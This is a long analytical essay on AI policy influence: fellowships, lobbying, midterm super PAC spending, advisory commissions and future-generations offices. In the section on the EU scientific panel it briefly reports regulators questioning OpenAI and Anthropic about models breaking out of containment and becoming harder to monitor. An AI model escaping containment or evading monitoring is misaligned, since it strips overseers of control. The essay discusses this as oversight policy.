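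Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress had so little patience for technology that advocates might get only one chance. Raji also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funders had a stake.

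Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Yet an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that money was the motive, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Senate offices said senators made the decisions. One said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science.

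Moskovitz's promise addresses the accusation of greed better than the accusation of conflict of interest. A fellow can favour a donor's opinions even if nobody profits, and voters cannot take this into account if they do not know who pays the fellow. The fear that attention to extinction would distract from present harms has held up less well. The only standalone AI bill that Congress had passed by August 2026 dealt with a present harm, sexual deepfakes. Attention to extinction may have taken some time away from other bills, but it did not lead to the licensing law the critics expected.

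### What the fellows did later

Later evidence shows that fellows worked on subjects their funders cared about, but does not show that they changed their hosts' minds. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon's profiles describe one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who did work "supporting export controls", and another who studied such controls at the Commerce Department. Many effective altruists favour these controls, but so do many national security conservatives outside the movement. A committee that already wants tighter controls is likely to pick a fellow who agrees.

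The fellows also did not form a bloc. Horizon had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Both fellows in the profiles received offers to stay in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to encourage donations, claims that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A donor who pays for one year may therefore put someone in government for much longer. A researcher could measure the effect by comparing offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and didn't.

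Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have also funded congressional AI fellowships run by a science association, according to a news report that belfry.rip reposted. If Congress banned outside salaries, company briefings would probably fill more of the gap in expertise. Transformer reports that they already fill some of it. Funding permanent expert staff would answer the objection to outside salaries without making Congress rely more on those briefings, and Zwetsloot hopes such staff will one day make his programme unnecessary.

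### Who gets meetings with ministers

Companies rarely need a fellowship to be heard. lgonza and a co-author counted meetings in the British government's published records from October 2024 to December 2025. Ministers had more than 530 meetings with the AI industry on AI policy, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, meetings with industry outnumbered those with everyone else by 8.7 to 1.

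That ratio comes from their count of 350 AI meetings at the department, of which 314 were with industry and the other 36 were not (314 / 36 ≈ 8.7). But lgonza and the co-author also put the non-industry total at 28, fewer than Google's 37 meetings, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1. The tally remains unconfirmed, and they have an interest in making ControlAI's opposition look large. They label the industry column "AI industry / pro-AI", so it may include groups that like AI but don't sell it.

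Industry had about nine meetings in ten on either count. The share was similar in Brussels, where the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites these figures as evidence that advocates are not in enough meetings.

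Access does not guarantee influence. Some of the British meetings probably dealt with investment, data centres or government contracts. The records also leave out special advisers, informal contacts and MPs' own meetings, and ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers. Ministers have still not introduced the binding rules they promised for the most powerful AI. Many companies would prefer this delay, but a government anxious about economic growth might have hesitated even if it had not heard from any company. Dür and colleagues found that citizen groups do better than business in EU lawmaking, but they studied bills the Commission had already proposed. Private meetings may have their greatest effect before that stage, by stopping a bill from being proposed.

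### Spending and results in the 2026 midterms

The effect of money is easier to see in American elections, because committees must report their spending. In 2026, two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI. The figures come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

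| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

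Leading the Future's win rate is higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate.

That candidate was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June even though his side spent nearly twice as much as the other side. The victory also cost Leading the Future money. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the committee's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again.

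Its largest general election bet also failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But a national swing to the Democrats decided many of these races. One Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, thought the war with Iran and its effects at home had mattered most to voters.

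Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. Public First chose candidates who already held its views. Two of its winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote major AI laws in their own states and will enter the House in January. Either might have won without the help, but supporting such candidates is one of the more promising uses of election money, since it puts people who know how to write AI laws where they can propose new ones.

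The effect on legislators who never face such a campaign is harder to see. One who watched Bores lose may decide not to sponsor a similar law, and nobody records the bills that go unwritten. Democrats have shown little sign of this so far, since several published strict frontier AI proposals within a month of the November election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than the industry's money. But Leading the Future does not need to win every race, because a few senators grateful for its support could be enough to sustain a filibuster or weaken a bill.

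### When companies ask for limits

By the autumn of 2026, some AI companies were themselves asking for limits. Three days after OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, it set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested, according to ETV Bharat, that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. AI company employees made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

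Employees could be useful allies for officials because they know what happens inside the companies and do not speak for management. The protest that cost Leading the Future $25 million shows that they can influence an executive. Getting a government to act is harder, and a letter only endorses an idea, so someone still has to turn it into a proposal.

Trump's administration took up part of what Amodei wanted. The accord of 29 September included provisions for external auditors but no limit on the pace of development, and the head of the president's new AI task force later rejected a pause. The companies' consent therefore coincided with progress on outside checks, which governments had already considered, but not on slowing down. That summer's hacking incidents may have contributed more to the checks than the essay did.

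Amodei's second step may need government help more than the first. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, so companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together might have to ask for permission. That permission could also protect them from newer rivals. If every company must wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, the leader loses time but becomes harder to overtake.

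David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, has long warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, and McHugh and colleagues found him still worried about it after the election. The danger depends on the type of rule. A licence costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 10% from a start-up earning $50 million. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued in 2023 that rules aimed at frontier models would instead burden the richest companies, because smaller ones would not build anything dangerous enough to qualify. He is right about laws that exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as Utah's bill would have done. Under a licensing rule, however, a start-up that hopes to build a frontier model would still need the licence.

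The AI companies disagree about regulation. In 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licences because they looked like "picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman was asking for them. In 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, while its president was funding a committee that wanted light ones. A mild federal law that also overrode stricter state laws could serve both aims.

Endorsement by the companies probably makes officials more receptive and also makes the rules more favourable to the companies. A minister or senator who knows that the largest developers will accept an audit can propose one with little political risk. The version that passes is then likely to be one the companies find acceptable, such as an accord that lets them dismiss their own auditors. If a company accepted a duty it had first opposed, that would be a good sign that its consent had done more than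 produce rules that suit it.

### More research or more advocacy?

People who want stricter rules also disagree about whom to fund to carry proposals into government. In an essay, the head of CeSIA argues for funding advocates, while acknowledging that CeSIA does this kind of work. The essay gives a ratio of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. Companies already ignore safety practices that experts have recommended for years, so the author expects another conversation with an official to achieve more than another paper. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

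The figures in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* only partly support this. By mid-2026, forty members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so about 15 months later. But this growth happened while researchers outnumbered advocates, so the ratio cannot have been a great obstacle to getting attention. Support is much scarcer: by the paper's count, roughly three members would push for safety even if doing so hurt them somewhat.

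Conversations may also achieve little. In a canvassing study that the essay cites, a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that funders should stop treating repetition as waste. A sceptic could conclude that each meeting is worth very little, although persuading one committee chair can matter more than persuading thousands of households.

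The case for more research is stronger when a bill needs exact wording. An expert who understood how companies test and train their models could have pointed out the gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident and its cost threshold before the bill appeared. Doing this applied work for a legislator's staff requires knowing the staff as well as the subject.

Advocates are probably the better investment where hardly anyone in a legislature understands the issue. Congress now has several competing frontier AI bills, so it needs people who can fix the drafting and others who can find Republican votes. But more advocacy could also turn AI safety into a party cause. The essay's answer is that AI policy is already partisan, but there is still much bipartisan support to lose. Two Republicans, Moran and Celeste Maloy, are among the sponsors of the current frontier AI bills.

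Hiring more advocates would also do little for long-term proposals if the advocates avoided the subject. The essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. They worried that an official who disagreed about a particular danger would stop reading, so the text named no specific risk. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

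## Do expert advisory commissions change policy?

Governments sometimes ask for proposals, usually by appointing a group of outside experts. Such a group has official standing that campaigners lack, and someone in government is expecting its report. But officials can normally ignore its recommendations. The table compares five bodies that have advised governments on AI since 2018.

| Body | Created by | Must anyone answer it? | Drafted legal text? | Working life | Furthest result |
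|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | Congress | No | Yes | 2019 to October 2021 | Clauses in the annual defence act |
| California's working group on frontier models | Governor | No | No | About nine months, to June 2025 | Duties in SB 53 |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Congress | No | No | Members first appointed in 2022 | Advice to the president |
| UK AI Council | Ministers | No | No | 2019 to 2023 | A national strategy |
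| EU scientific panel | The AI Act | Yes, the AI Office must assess its alerts | No | Two-year terms from June 2026 | Questions sent to OpenAI and Anthropic |

### How the American commission worked

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act signed in August 2018. According to C4ISRNET, the defence secretary, the commerce secretary and members of congressional committees chose its members. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle but no sitting legislators. Two members of the House, Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, had led the effort to create it, and by 2021 they were the senior members of the subcommittee responsible for military technology. MeriTalk reported that they had put some of the commission's recommendations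 into one defence act and hoped to put more into the next.

Most commissions write one report and close. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) instead published recommendations every few months, so that some were ready whenever congressional committees were drafting bills. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) included a table of funding requests and an appendix of draft legislative language. A congressional aide who liked an idea could start from that language, which saved work and made the idea less likely to change on its way into a bill.

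While the House and Senate were negotiating the fiscal 2021 act, the commission urged them to keep its clauses on a new committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials and extra money for university research, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*. NSCAI's *Final Report* of March 2021 supplied more draft laws, along with draft executive orders, and the commission stayed open for another six months to help officials use them. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would concentrate on the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the private Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the work, and Bajraktari became its head.

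### Checking the 19 recommendations

Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, said that legislators put 19 of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 defence act, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The act became law on 1 January 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) describes 20 sections on AI, seven about the Defense Department and 13 about the rest of government.

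The similar totals are a coincidence, because one section can contain several recommendations and some recommendations are in sections that are not about AI. Two of the examples in The Batch, testing recruits' computational thinking and training human resources staff to develop AI talent, have no section of their own in Stanford's list. Nineteen is a plausible count of the recommendations that appear somewhere in the act, but it doesn't show how many would have appeared there without the commission.

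Most of the civilian sections probably did not depend on the commission. They create a national AI initiative with a White House office, a committee of agencies, research institutes and work on standards. The commission issued its first set of recommendations in March 2020. Three senators had introduced a bill with the same main elements in May 2019, and the leaders of the House Science Committee introduced their own version the same month the recommendations came out. Another section, on "industries of the future", began as a Senate bill in January 2020. The commission's support may have helped to get these measures into the defence act, but they already had sponsors, drafts and committees behind them.

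Two organisations claim credit for one civilian section, which sets up a task force to plan shared computing power and data for researchers. NSCAI recommended such a task force in March 2020, while Stanford HAI, a university institute, says it had a leading role in shaping the legislation. Both may be right, in which case adding up each organisation's successes would count this section twice.

The commission can more plausibly claim credit for some of the seven defence sections, above all the one on the steering committee on emerging technology, which it had urged Congress to keep. Negotiators weakened even this clause. The final act permits the defence secretary to create the committee but does not require it, and the members it names are all from the Pentagon, though the secretary may add others. The committee was also due to expire in October 2024. The idea has lasted longer. The AI futures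 committee that Congress ordered in December 2025 is also led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, though its drafters may have either borrowed the arrangement or simply picked the two obvious officials.

Rigler also said the commission's concerns had led to a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department in January 2021. But the department had told Congress in June 2019 that it planned such a bureau, before the commission had recommended anything. The Batch's largest claim is that more than 190 laws passed in 2021 contained the commission's recommendations. That can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The figure may originally have been a count of bills or clauses.

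On a cautious estimate, NSCAI secured a handful of defence clauses that would not otherwise have passed that year and improved the chances of others. That is a good result for a temporary body that could only advise. Its most far-reaching proposals did worse. In its final report, NSCAI repeated its previous report's call for a White House council on technology competition and also called for a new university to train civil servants in digital skills. Neither existed when President Biden left office.

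A commission may not need legislators among its members if it has allies who can amend the right bill. For a rough comparison, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had four legislators as members, including Langevin, and also published draft legislation. About 25 of its 80 or so recommendations went into the same defence act, only slightly more than NSCAI's 19. Even that difference may be because cyber security was a more familiar subject.

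### Long-term risk or competition with China?

Most of NSCAI's agenda was about competition. Its final report has two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition*, a law firm's summary, lists a goal of staying two generations ahead of China in microchips and a proposal to spend up to $40 billion a year on AI research and development. NSCAI also wanted the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025, so its main deadline fell around the end of the presidential term that had just begun.

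Three of the 16 chapters are mainly about risks from the government's own use of AI. They cover autonomous weapons, whether officials can rely on AI systems, and civil liberties. One recommendation is that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This guards against a catastrophe and would matter more as AI improved. No chapter is about people losing control of advanced AI, partly because the commission finished more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The commission admitted in its July 2020 recommendations that many of AI's implications were still hypothetical (NSCAI, 2020).

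Critics quoted by The Batch warned that promoting military AI could start an arms race like the nuclear one. If they are right, some of the commission's achievements increased long-term risks. Its record is therefore good evidence that drafting legislative clauses helps get proposals adopted, but it gives little reason to think Congress would have accepted clauses about slowing AI down.

### California's working group

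California's group dealt with frontier AI directly. Governor Newsom announced it on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice, led it. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. It wrote no legal text and took no position on any bill.

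Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing facilities. On 9 July, about three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, and said he was following the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

| Working group's recommendation | Already in SB 1047? | In SB 53 as signed? |
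|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their safety practices | Yes | Yes |
| Developers report serious incidents to government | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who work on safety risks |
| Outside assessment of models | Yes, as annual audits | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No | No |
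| Thresholds that do not rely on computing power alone | Yes, training cost as well | Yes, company revenue as well |

Four of the six recommendations are in the law. All four were already in some form in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, so the group did not originate any of them. It more likely made them acceptable. The governor could sign a bill that resembled parts of SB 1047 because experts he had chosen now recommended those parts, and because the rest of SB 1047 had been dropped.

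The timing of the July amendment and Wiener's explanation both support this account, although Wiener, a senator, needed the governor's signature and so had good reason to credit the governor's experts. New York's RAISE Act, which passed the legislature that June, may also have contributed.

The group had less success with outside assessment. Wiener's July version would have required annual audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement in September, before the final votes. The experts had argued for outside checks in general terms. An NSCAI-style clause specifying who would do the audits and who would pay for them might have been harder to drop, though companies would still have opposed it.

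### Advice without a customer

The US National AI Advisory Committee shows that being established by law is not enough to give an advisory body influence. Congress created it in the fiscal 2021 defence act, which also included NSCAI's recommendations. The commerce secretary appoints its members from universities, companies and civil society. According to Stanford HAI's summary, they advise the president and the White House AI office on many subjects, including competitiveness, the state of the science, jobs and international cooperation, and a subcommittee covers AI in law enforcement.

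In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee asked the White House to fill vacant AI posts and requested more money for the standards agency NIST. The agencies concerned would have made these sensible requests anyway. President Biden's executive order that autumn included a reporting duty, but the committee had no part in administering it. No member of Congress had a particular stake in the committee's success, whereas Langevin and Stefanik had one in NSCAI's. The committee's wide remit also made its purpose hard to state.

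The UK AI Council had more influence at first but did not last as long. Ministers set it up in 2019 without legislation, with the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as chair. In January 2021 it published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy. The government announced in March that it would write one and published it in September. Because the announcement came only two months after the roadmap, officials may already have been planning a strategy when the council recommended one.

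The strategy did contain an early endorsement of long-term concerns, stating that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. That statement probably did not come from the council, whose roadmap had concentrated on research, skills, data and adoption by business.

In 2023 the government let the council close and turned to its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which could hire researchers and test models, while the council's part-time members could only advise. Ministers lost almost nothing by closing the council because it had no statute, no budget of its own and no duty that they depended on.

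### Can the EU's panel force action?

The EU's scientific panel has a power that none of the other four had. It can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and the office must assess it. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

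The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of members votes for the alert, which means at least 31 when all 60 seats are filled.
2. The panel sends the AI Office the facts and its reasons, with a contact at the company.
3. The office has two weeks to decide, counted from when it has all the information it needs.
4. The office either uses its powers, such as demanding documents, testing the model or requiring changes, or closes the alert.

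The panel can therefore force a decision but can't control what is decided. Demanding information from a developer is a smaller step, but it still requires the agreement of a third of the members, and the AI Office may refuse. The office also helps to run the panel's secretariat, and the regulation provides pay only for work the office has requested, so members who spend weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative may not be paid.

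In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts from that August, when the rules for general-purpose models would start to apply, until August 2026, when it would gain its full powers of investigation (Bertuzzi 2025). The plan failed because the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, two months before the end of that period (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

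Some of the delay went into choosing members. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, complained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed for national quotas. Every country would get a seat if it had a qualified applicant, and at least 48 of the 60 seats would go to nationals of EU and associated countries. Zenner feared another group of generalists who knew little about the most advanced models. The European Commission's list of members suggests that the panel is not such a group. It includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied catastrophic risks for more than a decade.

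No qualified alert was public by the end of November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) describes the panel's work so far but does not mention an alert. Neither do the enforcement news items in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The regulation does not expressly require the panel to publish its alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

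The panel has had some effect without issuing an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some of which the panel had contributed. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk cites a report that the office also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject of the October meeting.

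That match is the best available evidence of the panel's influence, but it is weak. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, before the special meeting, and those already covered safety, outside testing and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials would surely have asked about escapes even without a panel, so the experts are more likely to have improved the questions than to have caused them.

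Better questions would help the AI Office because the Commission lacks information about incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and European legislators doubt that this is enough, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An alert would leave a record that independent experts had warned of a particular danger, though it would not give the office more staff. If officials closed the alert and an accident followed, they would find that record hard to explain away.

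### Delay, or cover for a decision already made

A more cynical view is that governments appoint commissions to avoid deciding. The former British prime minister Harold Wilson is supposed to have said that royal commissions take minutes and waste years. Another suspicion is that governments use experts to endorse what they have already decided. The political scientist Christina Boswell calls this the substantiating use of knowledge, and distinguishes it from using knowledge to solve a problem.

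Research on American commissions supports neither view as a general rule. Amy Zegart argued in 2004 that presidents also use commissions to gather information, draw public attention to an issue and bring opposing interests to agreement. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) found that national security commissions were more likely to lead to reform when they followed a crisis. He argued that officials under pressure want a plan they can defend, and that a respected bipartisan group can provide one if its members agree. However, a crisis makes reform more likely even without a commission, so some of the commissions' apparent influence is probably due to the crisis. NSCAI is a partial exception because it had draft clauses and well-placed allies but did not follow a disaster.

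Although California's expert group succeeded, it partly fits the theory that governments appoint commissions to delay action. Newsom appointed the experts on the same day he vetoed SB 1047, so he avoided looking indifferent to catastrophic risk and companies gained a year. But if he had only wanted delay, he could have let SB 53 fail too. Endorsement explains the result at least as well, because Newsom already agreed that the state should act and his experts gave him a form of action he could accept.

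NSCAI also partly fits the endorsement theory. Langevin and Stefanik wanted the military to take AI more seriously, helped create a commission on AI, and received recommendations that matched their views. But they could not have written the clauses as easily themselves, and a commission that drafts clauses can change what passes even when its sponsors already share its aims.

It is easier to rule out mere endorsement when experts recommend something their sponsor doesn't want and the sponsor later does it. None of the five bodies offers a clear example. The EU panel is the most likely to produce one, because its members can start an alert themselves and the AI Office has to answer. If 31 of them voted for an alert about a model that the office had seen no need to test, and the office then tested it, it would be hard to say that the Commission had merely used its experts to justify what it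 already wanted to do.

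## Do offices created to represent the future help?

Future people cannot appoint anyone to represent them, so a few countries have created permanent offices to do it. These offices have drawn some attention to the long term, but there is little proof that they changed particular decisions. They seem a natural channel for long-term AI proposals because their job is to think decades ahead. Their clearest activity on AI is a series of hearings in Finland.

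### Four reforms and the incentives they target

In Cargill and John's edited volume, Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four reforms, each aimed at a different cause of political short-termism.

| Reform | How it would work | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Independent staff publish regular reports on long-term trends and the effects of policies | Politicians' ignorance of later effects, and how easily they can ignore them |
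| Futures assembly | 50 to 250 citizens, drawn by lot and paid about as much as legislators, give advice for two years | Pressure from elections, parties and donors |
| Posterity impact statements | A bill's sponsors publish its likely long-term effects | The temptation to push costs past the next election |
| Upper house for future generations | Citizens and experts, drawn by lot, can block any bill | Future people's lack of political power |

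The Office of Technology Assessment, an American research institute, produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress abolished it, although 91 percent of congressional staff in a 1990 survey found its reports useful or very useful. One analysis also credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

No government has tried a futures assembly, but Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, led to a referendum on abortion and influenced the country's climate plan. John and MacAskill expect governments to find an assembly's advice awkward to ignore because its members resemble the population.

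Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many governments already require. Legislators who proposed a harmful bill could face only embarrassment, or they could have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A British bill sponsored by Lord Bird would have made public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it never became law. For AI, such statements would involve a lot of guesswork. The sponsors of a bill to override state AI laws, for example, would have to estimate how it would affect the safety of systems that don't exist yet.

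John and MacAskill present the upper house as an idea for the coming decades or centuries. The state would set members' pensions long after they left the house, based on how well their decisions had turned out. In one version, current members would judge their predecessors, knowing that their successors would judge them in turn.

### Riedel's objections and John's reply

In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised the proposals using public choice theory, which assumes that politicians, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests. Riedel asked what would stop short-term interests from capturing the research institutes, and why governments should not fund academics instead. An assembly's members would have instructions to serve future people but no reward for doing so. Opponents of a project could also use posterity impact statements to delay it for present-day reasons, as they already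 do with environmental impact statements.

John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent turnover would make them harder to capture. He added that most governments already get more expert advice than they can handle and do not know whom to trust. He thought this strengthened the case for a small official body that condenses research, since the public would notice if ministers ignored it. But officials who cannot absorb the reports they already receive may not read another one, even from a source they trust.

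John conceded that an assembly has no strong way to make its members care more about future people, though he thought taking part might improve their motives somewhat. Its main purpose is to remove obstacles, such as the need to win an election. He also suggested that members might look further ahead than politicians because they expect to live for decades. This gives them little reason to care about people born in 2150, but if the danger from AI is ten years away, self-interest would be enough to make them care about it.

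John found the objection to impact statements the hardest to answer. An independent institute, rather than politicians, could write the statements, but he remained unsure how to stop parties from using them to attack their opponents. Riedel also pointed out that people can often check an environmental forecast within a reasonable time. But if a statement predicts a bill's effects 50 years from now, whoever wrote it will probably never have to answer for a mistake.

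### What four real offices achieved

Four offices have put parts of these ideas into practice, with very different powers.

| Office | Strongest power | Decision it is said to have changed | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Drafts resolutions that remain in force after an election | Government programmes that took up its ideas | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Could demand time to study a bill, which delayed it | None confirmed | Closed in 2006 |
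| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Could seek the suspension of official decisions | A power station near Tokaj | Lost its independence in 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2016 | Makes recommendations that public bodies must answer | A motorway near Newport | Completed ten years in 2026 |

Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament, four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research. It does not examine bills. Once in each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the future and the committee drafts parliament's reply. This reply can include resolutions, according to *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020). Once the full parliament approves the resolutions, the government reports every year on its response until the committee decides to end them.

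These resolutions address the risk that a new government will forget its predecessor's promises. But many are so general that responsibility falls on several ministries and nobody can easily check the results. A narrow resolution, such as one that calls for an annual report on the state's ability to test frontier models, would avoid this problem.

Some of the 14 people Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed said that ideas from the committee's reports on welfare reform, digital education and population later appeared in government programmes. This is fairly weak evidence, because six of the interviewees were current or former members or chairs of the committee, and the ministries may have had the same ideas independently.

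The committee may have had more effect by training politicians. Four of the six prime ministers who had taken office since 2000 were former members. One of them, Juha Sipilä, used his time as prime minister to start policies on subjects he had worked on there. But ambitious politicians may choose the committee, or their parties may send them to it, so this count does not show that membership changed how the prime ministers governed.

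*A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) provides a better test. It compares the same members' speeches before, during and after their service, which helps separate the committee's effect from the kind of person who joins it. Members spoke roughly one more sentence about the future in every 300, or one in every 15 speeches of 20 sentences each. Some of the increase may come from members presenting the committee's reports.

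Israel's commission had more formal power than Finland's committee. A special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the parliament's law committee. The World Future Council (2016), which promotes such offices, notes that the commission could initiate bills. Shoham could also demand information, attach opinions to other people's bills and insist on enough time to write those opinions.

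According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham rarely used his power to delay legislation because it risked antagonising everyone, and when he did use it, he worked behind the scenes. This makes his influence very hard to trace, because if a legislator dropped a clause to avoid a delay, there may be no record that the commission was responsible.

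Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and seek to suspend decisions that threatened serious environmental harm. His supporters credit him with helping to stop a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj vineyards, a World Heritage site. Winemakers also opposed the plant, and how much his intervention contributed is unconfirmed.

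Peter Davies, who helped develop the Welsh office, recalls in an essay for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development that the office grew out of a duty in the first Government of Wales Act to promote sustainable development. The commissioner cannot block anything, but public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and need a good reason not to follow them.

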